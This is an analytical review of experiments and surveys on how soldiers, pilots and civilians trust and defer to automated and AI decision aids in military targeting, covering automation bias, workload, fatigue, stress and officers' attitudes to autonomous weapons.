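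The robot's appearance mattered very little. In the university experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Making a targeting display look less human would probably do little to reduce this kind of deference.

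### Wrong recommendations for missiles and engines

The robot's advice was worthless on average. A more realistic problem is an aid that is usually helpful but lacks information the operator has. Cummings and Guerlain studied this in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, the operator has to pick a missile that can reach it in time and has a suitable warhead, and consider what would be lost by diverting it from its original target.

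In one experiment, 64 engineering students received about an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile once with a computer's recommendations marked on the table and once without them. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, whether or not these were correct. The recommendations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But students who received a wrong recommendation chose the wrong missile significantly more often than those who received a correct one.

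The test was small, and the students used paper instead of a working console. It compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the second group would have done with no advice. The extra intelligence may also have made that group's problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain say the result does not establish cause and effect, but they took it as a reason for caution. In the next prototype, the computer would find all the missiles that could reach the target, which is tedious for a person, but would not recommend one.

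An older study of pilots does include the missing comparison. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Mosier and colleagues (1992) simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. This is a much clearer case of automation bias than a student changing a guess, because the pilots were trained for the job and had other cockpit instruments that contradicted the advice.

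An aid can cause such errors and still improve results on average. In an experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, participants without an automated aid responded correctly 83.68% of the time, and those with one 88.67%. The aid was right in 88% of events, so people using it did about as well as the aid would have alone, which suggests that their supervision added very little. They also missed events that the aid failed to report, an error the researchers attributed to having the aid.

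For a weapon, a change in which errors people make can matter more than the average gain. Two operators without an aid will often make different mistakes, and one may catch the other's. If both follow the same aid, they are likely to misjudge the same aircraft. The average gain of five percentage points does not measure this risk.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found a similar trade-off among professional controllers. The controllers detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and better with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They were also more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but this did not prevent the loss of performance.

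Wrong advice can also do more harm than no advice. In a simulated process-control task, people who had come to depend on an aid after several perfect trials lost much more accuracy when it gave a wrong answer than when it stopped working. An operator whose aid stops working knows to start looking. A wrong target label gives no such signal, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the operator to take over when the weapon fails.

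### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their error analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

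The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. On either calculation, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

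The cause is less clear. The cadets scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who can recognise the aircraft have a reason, which others lack, to reject wrong advice. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but those scores are a rough measure of skill because they come from only five questions. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets earned a little course credit.

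Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the result, but accept that they cannot prove it. One of their findings counts against the AI explanation: across the two groups, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had accounted for the other differences. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, but it may have been their skill or effort.

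The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and concludes that aversion to algorithms was far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably misleading. The cadets' figure is based on 229 rounds counted as rejections out of 516, but 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, and that advice would have been correct in only about half of them. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, cadets would have turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

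The count seems more likely to include many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence about following bad advice than about refusing good advice. An army worried about disuse would need a different test, ideally one in which soldiers could choose whether to consult the machine.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Civilians switched at about the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of calibrated trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had been told. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. An operator who responds this way to an exaggerated test report will trust the weapon too much, so calibration also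 depends on honest reporting.

### Fighter pilots and one faulty drone

An operator may have to supervise several machines at once, some of which work better than others. Earlier laboratory studies found a *pull-down effect*, in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this effect.

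Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, supervised four drones from a realistic cockpit simulator. They had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a ground target. Each pilot flew six scenarios, and in four of them one drone was unreliable.

The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. They seem to have judged each drone separately, which is what Lee and See call specificity. The researchers had also given the drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see if this helped pilots distinguish them, but it had no detectable effect. The faulty drone did increase the pilots' workload, so one faulty machine can still draw the operator's attention away from the others.

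The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect. It also cannot show that experience was the reason for the pilots' judgement, because no novices flew the same scenarios. Lyons says the result needs replication. It may also depend on the kind of fault, since the pilots were looking for errors they could see in a drone's behaviour. A drone that flies perfectly but misidentifies its target might look just like the others.

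### Skill at the task and experience with the machine

Some evidence suggests that experts rely on machines less than beginners do. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the civilians did, and people who did well in practice switched less often. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's wrong reading of a mammogram.

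But the same study found that wrong advice significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also report that a poorly designed interface can contribute to automation bias in highly trained users, including pilots.

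These results conflict less if we separate skill at the task from experience with the machine. A skilled radiologist can see that the AI's reading does not match the image, and so has a reason to reject it. A pilot with thousands of hours on reliable automation has learned, correctly, that checking it usually finds nothing. Checking less saves effort on nearly every flight, but it is a mistake on the rare flight when the automation misses something. Veterans usually have both skill and long experience with the machine, so years of service are a poor guide to how well someone will supervise it.

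The kind of error probably matters as well. Experts may be good at rejecting wrong advice, because it gives them something specific to compare with what they know. If the machine gives no advice, nothing prompts them to use their knowledge. The cadet experiment tested only wrong advice, since participants could change their answer only after receiving advice. It therefore cannot show whether the cadets would have noticed an attacker that the system had failed to mark.

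If long experience with a reliable machine makes people stop checking it, training could include deliberate failures. Some evidence supports this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In laboratory work on how the bias develops over time, a failure of the aid also affected people more than a run of correct advice did. A few well-chosen failures in a simulator might therefore counteract many uneventful hours.

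But more checking would not prevent every error. The same laboratory work suggested that people can follow a wrong aid in three ways. They may leave some of the contrary information unchecked, look at it and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Practice with failures should help most with the first. An operator who looks at the altitude reading on the screen without registering it has still formally completed the check.

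Showing trainees failures could also make them trust a weapon too little. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers became more confident in working alone after using imperfect automation, which is useful only if they are better alone. If a weapon fails in every second training exercise but only once in a thousand engagements, graduates may switch it off when they need it. The course would therefore also have to teach them when the weapon fails.

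None of the military experiments described here randomly assigned people to train with or without simulated failures and then tested them on a weapon. The case for training with failures therefore depends on results from other tasks. We also do not know whether its effects on a crew would last a week or a whole deployment.

### From volunteers to soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The cadet experiment casts doubt on the second claim. A group of future officers scored 25 percentage points higher during practice than civilians of similar age and education, and followed bad advice less than half as often. Surveys of the public may still show which factors matter, but they are a poor guide to how often a soldier would follow bad advice.

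The cadets also differ from operators. They were about 22 years old and did not need experience with this kind of weapon system to take part. A sergeant with ten years in air defence may be more skilled, but also more used to letting the machine act without intervening. These differences would affect the error rate in opposite directions, so we cannot simply adjust the cadets' rate up or down to estimate that of operators.

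Volunteers also work without a chain of command. A soldier may follow a machine's advice because a standing order requires it, or reject the advice because the last person who fired on the wrong target faced a court martial. A student circling a missile on a sheet of paper is under neither influence. These experiments were also not designed to measure whether people feel less responsible for a shot that a machine recommended, which could affect how carefully they check the next one.

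The experiments also use unusual odds. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and a weapon with that error rate would never enter service. Half of the marked images in the drone task showed enemies, whereas on most days almost everything an air-defence crew sees is harmless. Researchers use such odds because they need many errors to study in a short session. A real operator might get correct advice for months before the system's first serious mistake. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate aids, that long run of correct advice would make the mistake harder to catch.

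## Experiments on workload, stress and fatigue

Most of the people in those experiments were rested and had a single task. A weapon operator may have several tasks at once, almost nothing to do for hours, or good reason to be afraid. People often call all three conditions stress, but each may affect reliance on a machine differently.

### One pilot and four drones

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator and had them direct four drones against enemy air defences. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flying hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and included five possible targets, some real and some decoys. A tablet in the cockpit combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each target. Under the rules of engagement,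 a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the readings from individual drones to check the score.

The researchers varied the workload and whether the confidence scores were right. To raise workload, they turned some nearby fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. The recommendations were all good in one mission and all bad in another. In the other two, the first three were good and the last two bad, or the reverse. (A list of conditions in the paper gives different patterns for two of the missions, but the trust ratings make sense only with this version.) Every participant flew all four missions, in varying order. This *repeated-measures* design compares people with themselves, so a difference between missions can't come from one group being more trusting than another.

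Participants rated their trust on the tablet from 1 to 5 throughout each mission, and the scale blinked if they did not use it for 45 seconds. After they attacked a target or dismissed it as a decoy, they learned from a message whether they had been right.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones. Participants also followed the recommendations less often when most were bad, so both trust and reliance adjusted appropriately within minutes. But they identified fewer targets correctly in those missions. They could not work out which targets were decoys just from knowing that the scores were unreliable, and being able to check individual drones did not fully compensate for this.

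The messages probably helped a great deal. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments never learned who had been right, and they kept deferring to a robot that answered at random. A crew that fires at an aircraft beyond the horizon may not learn what it was for days, and may never find out if it holds fire.

The running trust score did not significantly predict performance. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission correlated with both accuracy and compliance, but this is weak evidence that trust improved either, because good recommendations would raise all three even if trust had no effect.

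The hostile boats had little effect, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding them was too easy. In one of the two missions with hostile boats, participants who reported a heavier workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer targets correctly. If busy people simply relied on the machine, we would expect them to follow more recommendations. But this is one correlation among 28 people, and nothing similar appeared in the other missions.

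The researchers had also hoped to measure trust from physiological signals. Because of mistakes in the procedure, they collected these data only from the pilots. The simulator's metal shell also interfered with the wrist sensors, so only the heart data were usable. The pilots' heart rates differed very slightly around the moments when they learned whether they had been right, which is far from a working measure of trust. The researchers' employer, the simulation and training company CAE USA, paid for the study.

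### Four drones or eight

The running trust score came from an earlier experiment by Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, reported in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). They asked 28 adults, five of whom had operated drones, to find 20 survivors of an imaginary tornado and deliver supplies to them. The system suggested flight paths, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes.

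To validate the score, the researchers compared each person's latest rating with what they did next. Participants could accept suggestions unread, read them first, or reject them unread. As expected, people who reported higher trust accepted unread suggestions more often, and the relationship was statistically clear but moderate. Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. The score therefore seems a reasonable record of people's attitudes, but with so few cases we have less evidence that it predicts when people will accept suggestions unread, which is the most dangerous behaviour with a weapon.

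The experiment also found that participants rejected more good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones. Scielzo and Lin report a similar effect in the F-16 simulator, but there the first three recommendations were also the majority, so participants may have been responding to the larger number rather than to the order. In the tornado missions, good and poor periods were equally long whichever came first. An operator whose weapon raises two false alarms early in a watch might likewise discount its correct warnings for the rest of that watch.

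Hartzler and colleagues raised workload by doubling the number of drones.

| | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Search area, square miles | 1.85 | 3.60 |
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Interactions with each drone | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Interactions with all drones | 34 | 43 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 51 | 57 |

Participants interacted with the drones only about 25% more in total when they had twice as many, so each drone got less attention. On average, they used only seven of the eight for deliveries. Their trust and their responses to the suggestions did not change detectably.

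The fall in the number of survivors found is hard to interpret because the search area also doubled while the number of survivors to find stayed the same. Hartzler and colleagues think the harder search was the likely cause, since the share of survivors who received supplies did not fall significantly.

The unchanged reliance is also limited reassurance, because participants still had time to read most suggestions. Drawing on earlier research, Hartzler and colleagues argue that trust affects behaviour most when checking the machine means neglecting something else. They also warn that constant overload would force people to accept suggestions even when their trust is low. Too many tasks can thus increase reliance without increasing trust, although neither of these experiments overloaded people to that degree. At the lighter loads tested, the results suggest at most that busy people are less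 discriminating in how they use advice.

Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that estimated one person can actively control at most four drones. Four isn't a safe number for every task, because the limit depends on how much of the operator's time each drone takes up. Suppose an operator can leave each drone alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds to deal with it. Each drone takes up 30 seconds in every 120, so one person can manage four. If the operator instead needs three minutes to check a target, each drone takes up 180 seconds in every 270, and one person can manage only one. Reliability matters too. Hartzler and colleagues cite research in which unreliable machines reduced trust more as the number under one operator grew, and the fighter pilots in Lyons's experiment had more work when one of their four drones was faulty.

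The same calculation is misleading for autonomous weapons. A weapon that does not require approval can be left alone indefinitely, so one person could nominally supervise hundreds of them without checking any targets. A useful limit on the number of weapons per operator would have to specify how many targets the operator must check in a given time, and what happens when several need checking at once.

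### Long watches

Boredom also causes errors, and giving one operator more vehicles might relieve it. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and they missed more jumps as time passed. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) describe a more military version, in which people on a simulated three-hour sentry watch had to tell friends from enemies. Those who took caffeine made fewer errors as the watch went on than those who took a placebo, so fading alertness probably caused some of the errors.

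Head and colleagues then tested whether tiredness from one task affects a later decision to shoot. On separate days, 20 infantry soldiers either watched a documentary about trains or spent 49 minutes at a screen, pressing a button for every digit except 3. During the digit task they grew slower and missed more of the digits that required a response.

Afterwards the soldiers went to a live-fire range where targets appeared for 0.6 seconds. They had to shoot when two white lines on the target formed a T and hold fire when they did not. The lines formed a T on four targets in five. Their decision errors rose from 32% after the documentary to 48% after the digit task, but their aim was no worse. After the digit task, the soldiers who fired fastest were the most likely to shoot when they should have held fire.

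Head and colleagues explain this kind of error as a habit that people fail to interrupt. When nearly every target is one to shoot, firing becomes automatic, and a person may notice the sign to hold fire too late to stop. An operator who has approved almost every prompt during a shift could make the same mistake. But an operator with ten seconds has a much better chance of stopping than a soldier with 0.6 seconds, so the effect may be smaller for the operator.

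A long, quiet watch therefore makes people worse at telling targets apart, and it can also make them rely more on the machine without choosing to. If a tired operator no longer notices targets the machine has failed to mark, the crew sees only the ones it marks. However, the sentries and infantrymen had no machine to rely on, so these experiments do not test whether bored operators are more likely to let a machine decide.

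### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Johnston and Paris also trace the programme to a 1987 incident in which an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles before the crew fired a shot in defence. The programme therefore had to address both firing too readily and firing too late.

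*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes initial trials in which ten teams worked in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew tracks and fights other ships and aircraft. The researchers varied the number of contacts and how ambiguous they were. Aircraft of uncertain origin flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, and the scenarios ended without revealing the aircraft's intentions.

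Observers recorded 148 errors. In the most common type, which occurred 33 times, teams lost the tactical picture, their overall sense of where everything was and what it was doing. In another 21 cases, nobody acted on a report from within the team. Teams issued warnings late ten times and too early only twice. The trials had no calm condition for comparison, so we cannot tell how many of these errors stress caused.

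*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that, in later tests, experienced officers confused similar track numbers, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first judgement of a threat despite new information. An operator who makes these mistakes cannot properly check the label a machine gives an aircraft, because they are comparing it with wrong information.

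The researchers designed a new display to reduce the load on memory. It showed each aircraft's past height and distance as a graph and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. They left as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Eight expert teams worked through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the new display and two without.

With the display, teams identified significantly more critical contacts early and midway through the scenario and were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or point fire-control radar at more aircraft, which suggests that the display helped them distinguish threats without making them generally more aggressive.

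The officers also rated the display highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the researchers measured only threat recognition and required actions, not wrongful shots. They also didn't test what would happen if the display's assessment was wrong. The experiment therefore supports showing operators the evidence behind a label, but it doesn't show whether they would then reject an incorrect one.

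### Training for stress

The programme also developed a three-stage course, which Driskell and Johnston describe in *Stress Exposure Training*. Trainees learn what stress will feel like and which errors it tends to cause, then practise skills such as directing their attention, and finally use those skills under gradually increasing pressure.

Several experiments support parts of this approach. In one, people who received the information before a stressful decision task felt less anxious and made fewer errors than those who had only general instructions. In another, trainees practised under either noise or time pressure and then worked under the other. The benefits of the training carried over to the new kind of stress, and in a companion experiment they also carried over to a new task. This matters for weapons crews because no course can rehearse every kind of attack. However, noise and time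 pressure are more like each other than either is like an incoming missile, so the benefits may not carry over as well to a real attack.

Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment in which training under calm conditions improved decisions in calm conditions but not under time pressure. They also report that practising two tasks separately does not seem to help people do them together, so an operator who must answer the radio while judging tracks needs to practise both at once. Repeating one drill too often is also risky, because people may persist with the drilled response after it has stopped being correct.

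One result complicates Sharkey's preference for slow deliberation. People trained to decide quickly, considering few options and searching for information unsystematically, did better on a realistic task than people trained to compare every option. When time is short, a quick search may be better than a thorough one that can't be finished. However, the experiment compared two ways of reaching a decision. It did not test whether quickly checking a machine's recommendation is better than not checking it.

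### Fear

Fear is the hardest of the three conditions to study, and there is little evidence on it. *Survival scores research* tested police officers in a scenario designed to be as stressful as possible. As stress rose, the officers' heart rate, blood pressure and levels of the stress hormone cortisol increased, and they performed worse. They had no automated adviser, so the study doesn't show whether frightened people are more or less likely to follow a machine's advice.

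Stress can also weaken the checks crew members provide for one another. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which three-person teams made decisions under normal or high stress. Under high stress, people thought less as members of a team and more as individuals, and teams that lost this shared outlook performed worse. Teams that had practised giving each other feedback in a realistic simulation kept more of the shared outlook and did better under stress. In a combat information centre, the person who notices that an aircraft is climbing may not be the one deciding whether to fire. If stress stops that report from reaching the decision-maker, he or she has less evidence for questioning the machine's label.

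These results fit the theory that fear narrows attention and makes people less discriminating. They do not show that fear increases reliance on a machine, because narrowed attention could lead an operator either to follow the machine or to ignore it. None of the experiments frightened people and then gave them a machine's recommendation to accept or reject.

### Lost sleep and the decision to shoot

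Sleep loss is easier to study, but the results conflict. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2019) with 15 soldiers. The soldiers made more errors in a demanding test of telling friend from foe after one night with only two hours allowed for sleep, and again after a second such night. Their accuracy in hitting enemies did not change.

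Head and colleagues found the same pattern after the digit task, which impaired judgement but not aim. This may explain some of the conflict, because many experiments measure only aim. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks*, for example, found that sleep loss had no effect on shooting accuracy. An army that tested tired soldiers only on a target range could conclude that they were fit to fight when they had become worse at choosing whom to shoot.

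Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance*, had 32 Dutch soldiers clear virtual rooms containing both armed and unarmed people, once after normal sleep and once after a night awake. The lost sleep made no significant difference to how often the soldiers shot someone unarmed.

All the soldiers took the rested test first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. They took the second test in the morning, when the effects of a lost night tend to be milder than during the night itself. Each soldier could also make at most four such errors per test, and most made one or none, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. This result therefore does not refute the earlier ones.

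Training may protect people to some extent. In the Dutch experiment, special forces operators averaged 0.27 wrongful shootings and the less extensively trained support soldiers 0.88, though armies also select special forces more strictly. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites earlier experiments in which lost sleep harmed the live-fire accuracy of conventional troops but not of special forces. In the paper's own experiment, participants who went several nights with little sleep told friend from foe about equally well with caffeine and with a placebo. Caffeine had helped in the simulated sentry watch, so it may do more for alertness on a dull watch than for judgement in a short test.

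Lost sleep may also make people more willing to take risks. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions. In one common test, people pump up a virtual balloon for a reward that they lose if it bursts. It's unclear what this implies for air defence, where firing on a doubtful label and holding fire are both risky. The shooting experiments did not include a machine's advice, so they cannot show whether tired operators rely on it more, but they do suggest that tired operators are worse at the judgement needed to check it.

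### Laboratory stress and combat

In a pilot version of the Dutch virtual reality test, special forces operators rated their stress at 35 out of 100 on average, and regular marines at 39. The operators' ratings did not differ significantly from those in live training with aggressive actors and paint ammunition. Virtual reality can therefore be about as stressful as a realistic exercise, but the exercise was only moderately stressful for these men, who knew they would not be killed.

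Driskell and Johnston accept that trainees generally know they are safe, but argue that moderate realism is enough for training and may even be better, because overwhelmed trainees learn little and lose confidence. This is a reasonable way to design a course, but we can't use it to estimate how often the same people would approve a wrong target in combat, because we don't know whether errors rise steadily with fear or jump once fear passes a certain level.

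The experiments were also short. The F-16 and tornado missions lasted no more than 15 minutes, and most of the sleep experiments lasted a few days at most. A ship's crew may spend months on deployment, sleeping badly and seeing nothing hostile, and then have less than a minute to deal with several missiles. None of these experiments reproduced that change from too little work to too much in people who were tired and afraid.

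## Surveys of soldiers and field trials with armed robots

Few participants in the laboratory experiments would ever decide how an army uses a weapon, but Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers who might. In October 2023, he asked students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study, how much they would trust a new military technology that uses AI. Nearly 100 gave usable answers.

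### Which features change officers' trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people judge scenarios whose features vary at random. Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts the technology against an equally capable enemy. The officer then rated nine versions of the technology, one at a time, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). For example, one version might be a fully autonomous airborne strike system that is highly precise, unregulated and also in use in China. It would kill 20 to 22 civilians, save up to two soldiers and contribute moderately to the mission.

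Because each feature is randomized independently, the fully autonomous versions are, on average, as precise and as deadly to civilians as the others. If officers trust them less, autonomy is probably the reason. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 scale, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: lowest level to highest | −0.31 |
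| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |
| Control: shared between person and machine to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths lowered trust the most by far, by more than a full step. Full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a step, and the combination of full autonomy and strikes, which comes closest to an autonomous weapon, lowered it by 0.12. More human control did not always mean more trust, since officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Trust did not clearly differ by which other country had the technology, or by whether it operated on land, in the air or in space.

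International regulation raised trust almost as much as maximum precision did. Regulation may lead to better testing, but it does not by itself make a weapon hit the right target. An officer who trusts a weapon more because international rules cover it could therefore trust it more than its performance justifies.

The officers were, on average, less sceptical than Lushenko's emphasis suggests. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint, even though many of the versions killed large numbers of civilians. Only the versions with the most civilian deaths scored below the midpoint, at 0.47.

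The officers surveyed also knew how each version had turned out. It is easier to judge a weapon known to have killed two civilians and saved 200 soldiers than to decide whether to use it before the outcome is known, as an operator must. The results show which outcomes officers care about, but not whether they can predict which weapon will produce them.

The survey's results seem more relevant to weapons than to strategic advice, because the scenario described an Army technology in a war already under way, with strikes among its uses. Lushenko, though, presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. He defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines trust with reliance. The officers only gave ratings and never had to use the technology.

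About 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. The extra ratings show more clearly how these officers weigh civilian deaths against precision, but not whether other officers agree. Lushenko also showed each officer one scenario twice. The two answers matched 87% of the time, so some officers answered differently about the same weapon within a single sitting.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article, quotes some of the same officers' comments, so its results appear to come from the same survey and should not count as an independent finding. It also reports a survey of nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate versions, especially when these contributed most to the mission.

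This could be a sign of overtrust, or the cadets may have understood the errors and judged that the mission justified them. In the War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. He argues that being used to a technology can make people less critical of it without helping them understand it.

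### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

Lushenko also ran a simpler experiment at the two war colleges in the same month, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). Lushenko randomly assigned the officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a baseline group read about AI with neither detail specified. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

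Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions without human oversight, with trust 18.8% below the baseline. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, their support was about 6.5% above the baseline and significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and considers it a serious problem, because officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that they do not believe in. In the podcast he suggests that senior leaders have taught officers to support such weapons by describing them as decisive in future wars. The experiment did not test this explanation.

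Officers can also reasonably support a weapon they don't fully trust if the alternatives look worse, as they do for the guard at the gate. But if officers adopt weapons for this reason, surveys of trust will underestimate how much armies use them.

### Australian cadets and the word "robot"

In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). They asked how willing the trainees would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots with different degrees of independence.

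About 94% of the trainees were at least somewhat willing if a person controlled every function, and about 87% if the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions on its own. This fell to 51.7% for a robot that used preprogrammed decision-making to apply force in a predefined area. For a robot that could decide on the use of force independently, about 42% of navy trainees, 48% of army trainees and 50% of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, which works out at roughly 47% overall. The others were willing or undecided. These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would be unwilling.

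The trainees may also have been reacting to the word "robot". Galliott and Wyatt note that some of the descriptions could fit equipment the Australian forces already use, including the Phalanx gun, and doubt that the trainees would refuse to serve alongside it. They also report that Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the question said that the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. A survey that describes only how independently a weapon operates leaves out much of what would matter to someone deciding whether to use it.

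When the trainees rated possible risks, 86% rated targeting accuracy as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control and 59.4% accountability. They cared much less about cost. This suggests that a good record of hitting the right targets would reassure many of them more than arguments about legal responsibility, though none of them had yet held a command.

In a related paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that junior officers would be less put off by a weapon that was hard to use than by one whose decisions were unreliable or opaque, or which they could not properly monitor. Their survey covered five aids to monitoring:

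- a way to find out who authorised the robot's actions
- a description of what it plans to do
- a measure of the risk it will accept when targeting
- confirmation that it has understood a command
- its level of confidence in its decisions

A commander planning a strike hours ahead could use all five, but an operator with 50 seconds before a missile arrives could perhaps use only the confidence level, and only if it was accurate. The paper also reports what officers think would help them. To find out whether a display of the robot's plans improves decisions, researchers would have to test people with and without it, as the Navy did with its new warship display.

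### How sure the machine should be

The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, gave soldiers four questionnaires between December 2023 and September 2024, some at field exercises and some online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 respondents to the first questionnaire gave written opinions on fully autonomous weapons. Some said they would never use one, some wanted a person to supervise the weapon, give permission or pull the trigger, and some would accept the machine's decisions on identifying, targeting and attacking.

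Respondents generally expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and reduce soldiers' workload. But some respondents indicated that soldiers would need to stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working. If they did, the weapon might save little work, at least until they trusted it enough to look away. Respondents' doubts were mostly practical, about malfunctions, bad weather, batteries, lost connections and a machine's inability to adapt to unexpected events.

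In the written answers, respondents wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and some proposed 100% for friendly forces and civilians. In a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers were asked how high the AI's confidence would have to be before they acted on its output. They required at least 60%, and 70–80% on average.

These demands are less strict than they sound. The ship's system in the earlier example classified 95% of tracks correctly, yet most of its "hostile" labels were wrong. A commander who asks for 90% accuracy could get a weapon with the same fault. The confidence figure is more useful to an operator because it applies to the target on the screen. If the machine's confidence is well founded, acting at 75% means being wrong up to a quarter of the time, which makes sense only if a wrongful attack is no more than three times as bad as a missed enemy. With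 a threshold of 90%, a wrongful attack can be up to nine times as bad, and a threshold of 100% would mean never firing.

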